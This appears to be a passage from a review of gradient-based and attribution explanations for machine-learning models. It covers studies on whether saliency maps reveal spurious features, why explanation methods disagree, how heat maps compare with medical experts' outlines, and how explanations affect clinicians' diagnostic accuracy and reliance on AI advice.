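The median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predicted labels were wrong.

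*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) added a group without explanations. The study randomly assigned 200 people to be told or not told about possible spurious features. Among those not told, the flawed model's median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The rating with SmoothGrad was also 3 among those who were told, and only a method that tests for a concept chosen in advance lowered it to 2.

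The maps could also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues trained one dog classifier to rely on a tag and another to ignore it, then compared each classifier's maps for tagged photographs with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, plain gradients scored 0.71 for the classifier that used the tag and 0.76 for the one that ignored it, so a bright patch over the tag was not evidence that the classifier relied on it.

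The researchers knew which classifier was which because they had added the tag to other photographs and checked whether the predictions changed. Adding the tag is a more direct test than a map, but an analyst has to suspect the tag first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal spurious features that nobody suspected.

### When explanations disagree

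*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said that two attributions disagreed if the top features, their order or their signs differed. Nearly all ignored differences in the size of the scores, which they did not consider comparable between methods.

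Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news articles and photographs. On the tables, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. This is expected, because the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, which can rank features differently, as in the investment example.

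On photographs, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was only 0.001 across pixels. The correlation between LIME and SHAP was 0.90, but these methods scored larger patches of the image, so the two correlations are not directly comparable.

To see how people choose between explanations, the researchers showed 25 academics and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. When participants thought the two disagreed, they chose SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient × input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because it favours explanations that hide a model's unexpected behaviour.

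In the paper, 86% of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements at work, but only 14 people responded. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanations agree more. Analysts would then have less need to choose between them, but two explanations can agree and both be misleading. When explanations disagree because they measure different things, deciding which of those things to measure is more useful than making the explanations agree.

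### Heat maps and expert outlines in medicine

Medical researchers often compare heat maps with experts' outlines using intersection over union, which is the area that both regions cover divided by the area that at least one covers. Two regions of equal size that share 84% of their area score about 0.72.

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), Grad-CAM reached this score on 912 lung scans. This suggests much better localisation than plain saliency maps achieved for collapsed lungs in the previous tests, though the tasks and measures differ.

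A close match with an expert's outline is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model. Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) summarises a study of tissue images in which Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, matched pathologists' outlines best, with a score of 0.52, while SHAP did best on a measure of faithfulness.

Some studies ask clinicians for their opinion of the maps. In *PulmoX-Net*, also from 2026, clinicians gave 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility. All 100 came from correct predictions, so we cannot tell from the rating whether maps for wrong predictions would have scored lower.

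Some researchers use the plausibility of a heat map to judge whether to trust a prediction. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors* (2025) advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heat map extended beyond the tumour. This rule could catch some errors but may miss others, since people in the bird study found maps for wrong predictions almost as convincing as maps for correct ones.

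### Clinicians' accuracy

The lung-scan study also reports that Grad-CAM raised three radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% and cut their reading time by about a quarter. But the radiologists always read the scans without the Grad-CAM maps first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing each scan a second time. Separating the two effects would have required varying the order.

A larger trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, tested 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results. Each participant looked for bleeding in 50 head scans under three conditions: no AI, AI predictions alone, and AI predictions with annotated scans. The AI's advice was correct 80% of the time.

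Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. A clinician who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 88% of the time. This comparison doesn't measure how much the annotations added, because it combines their effect with that of the correct prediction itself.

Explanations can raise accuracy by making people follow advice more often. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 scans and is right on 80. If explanations make clinicians 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, they gain 8 correct decisions and lose 2. Their accuracy rises by 6 points, although they are no better at recognising bad advice. If the AI were right only half the time, they would gain nothing. In the head-scan trial, rejecting correct advice did more harm overall than accepting wrong advice, so following the AI more often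 could have helped.

A *Nature Medicine* study from August 2026 found the opposite problem, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Clinicians performed best when they saw only the AI's prediction, and seeing an explanation before forming their own view made users rely more on the AI. The findings suggest asking clinicians to commit to an initial diagnosis before they see the AI's output. Neither summary specifies whether the explanations used gradients, so these two studies are evidence about explanations in general, not gradient maps in particular.
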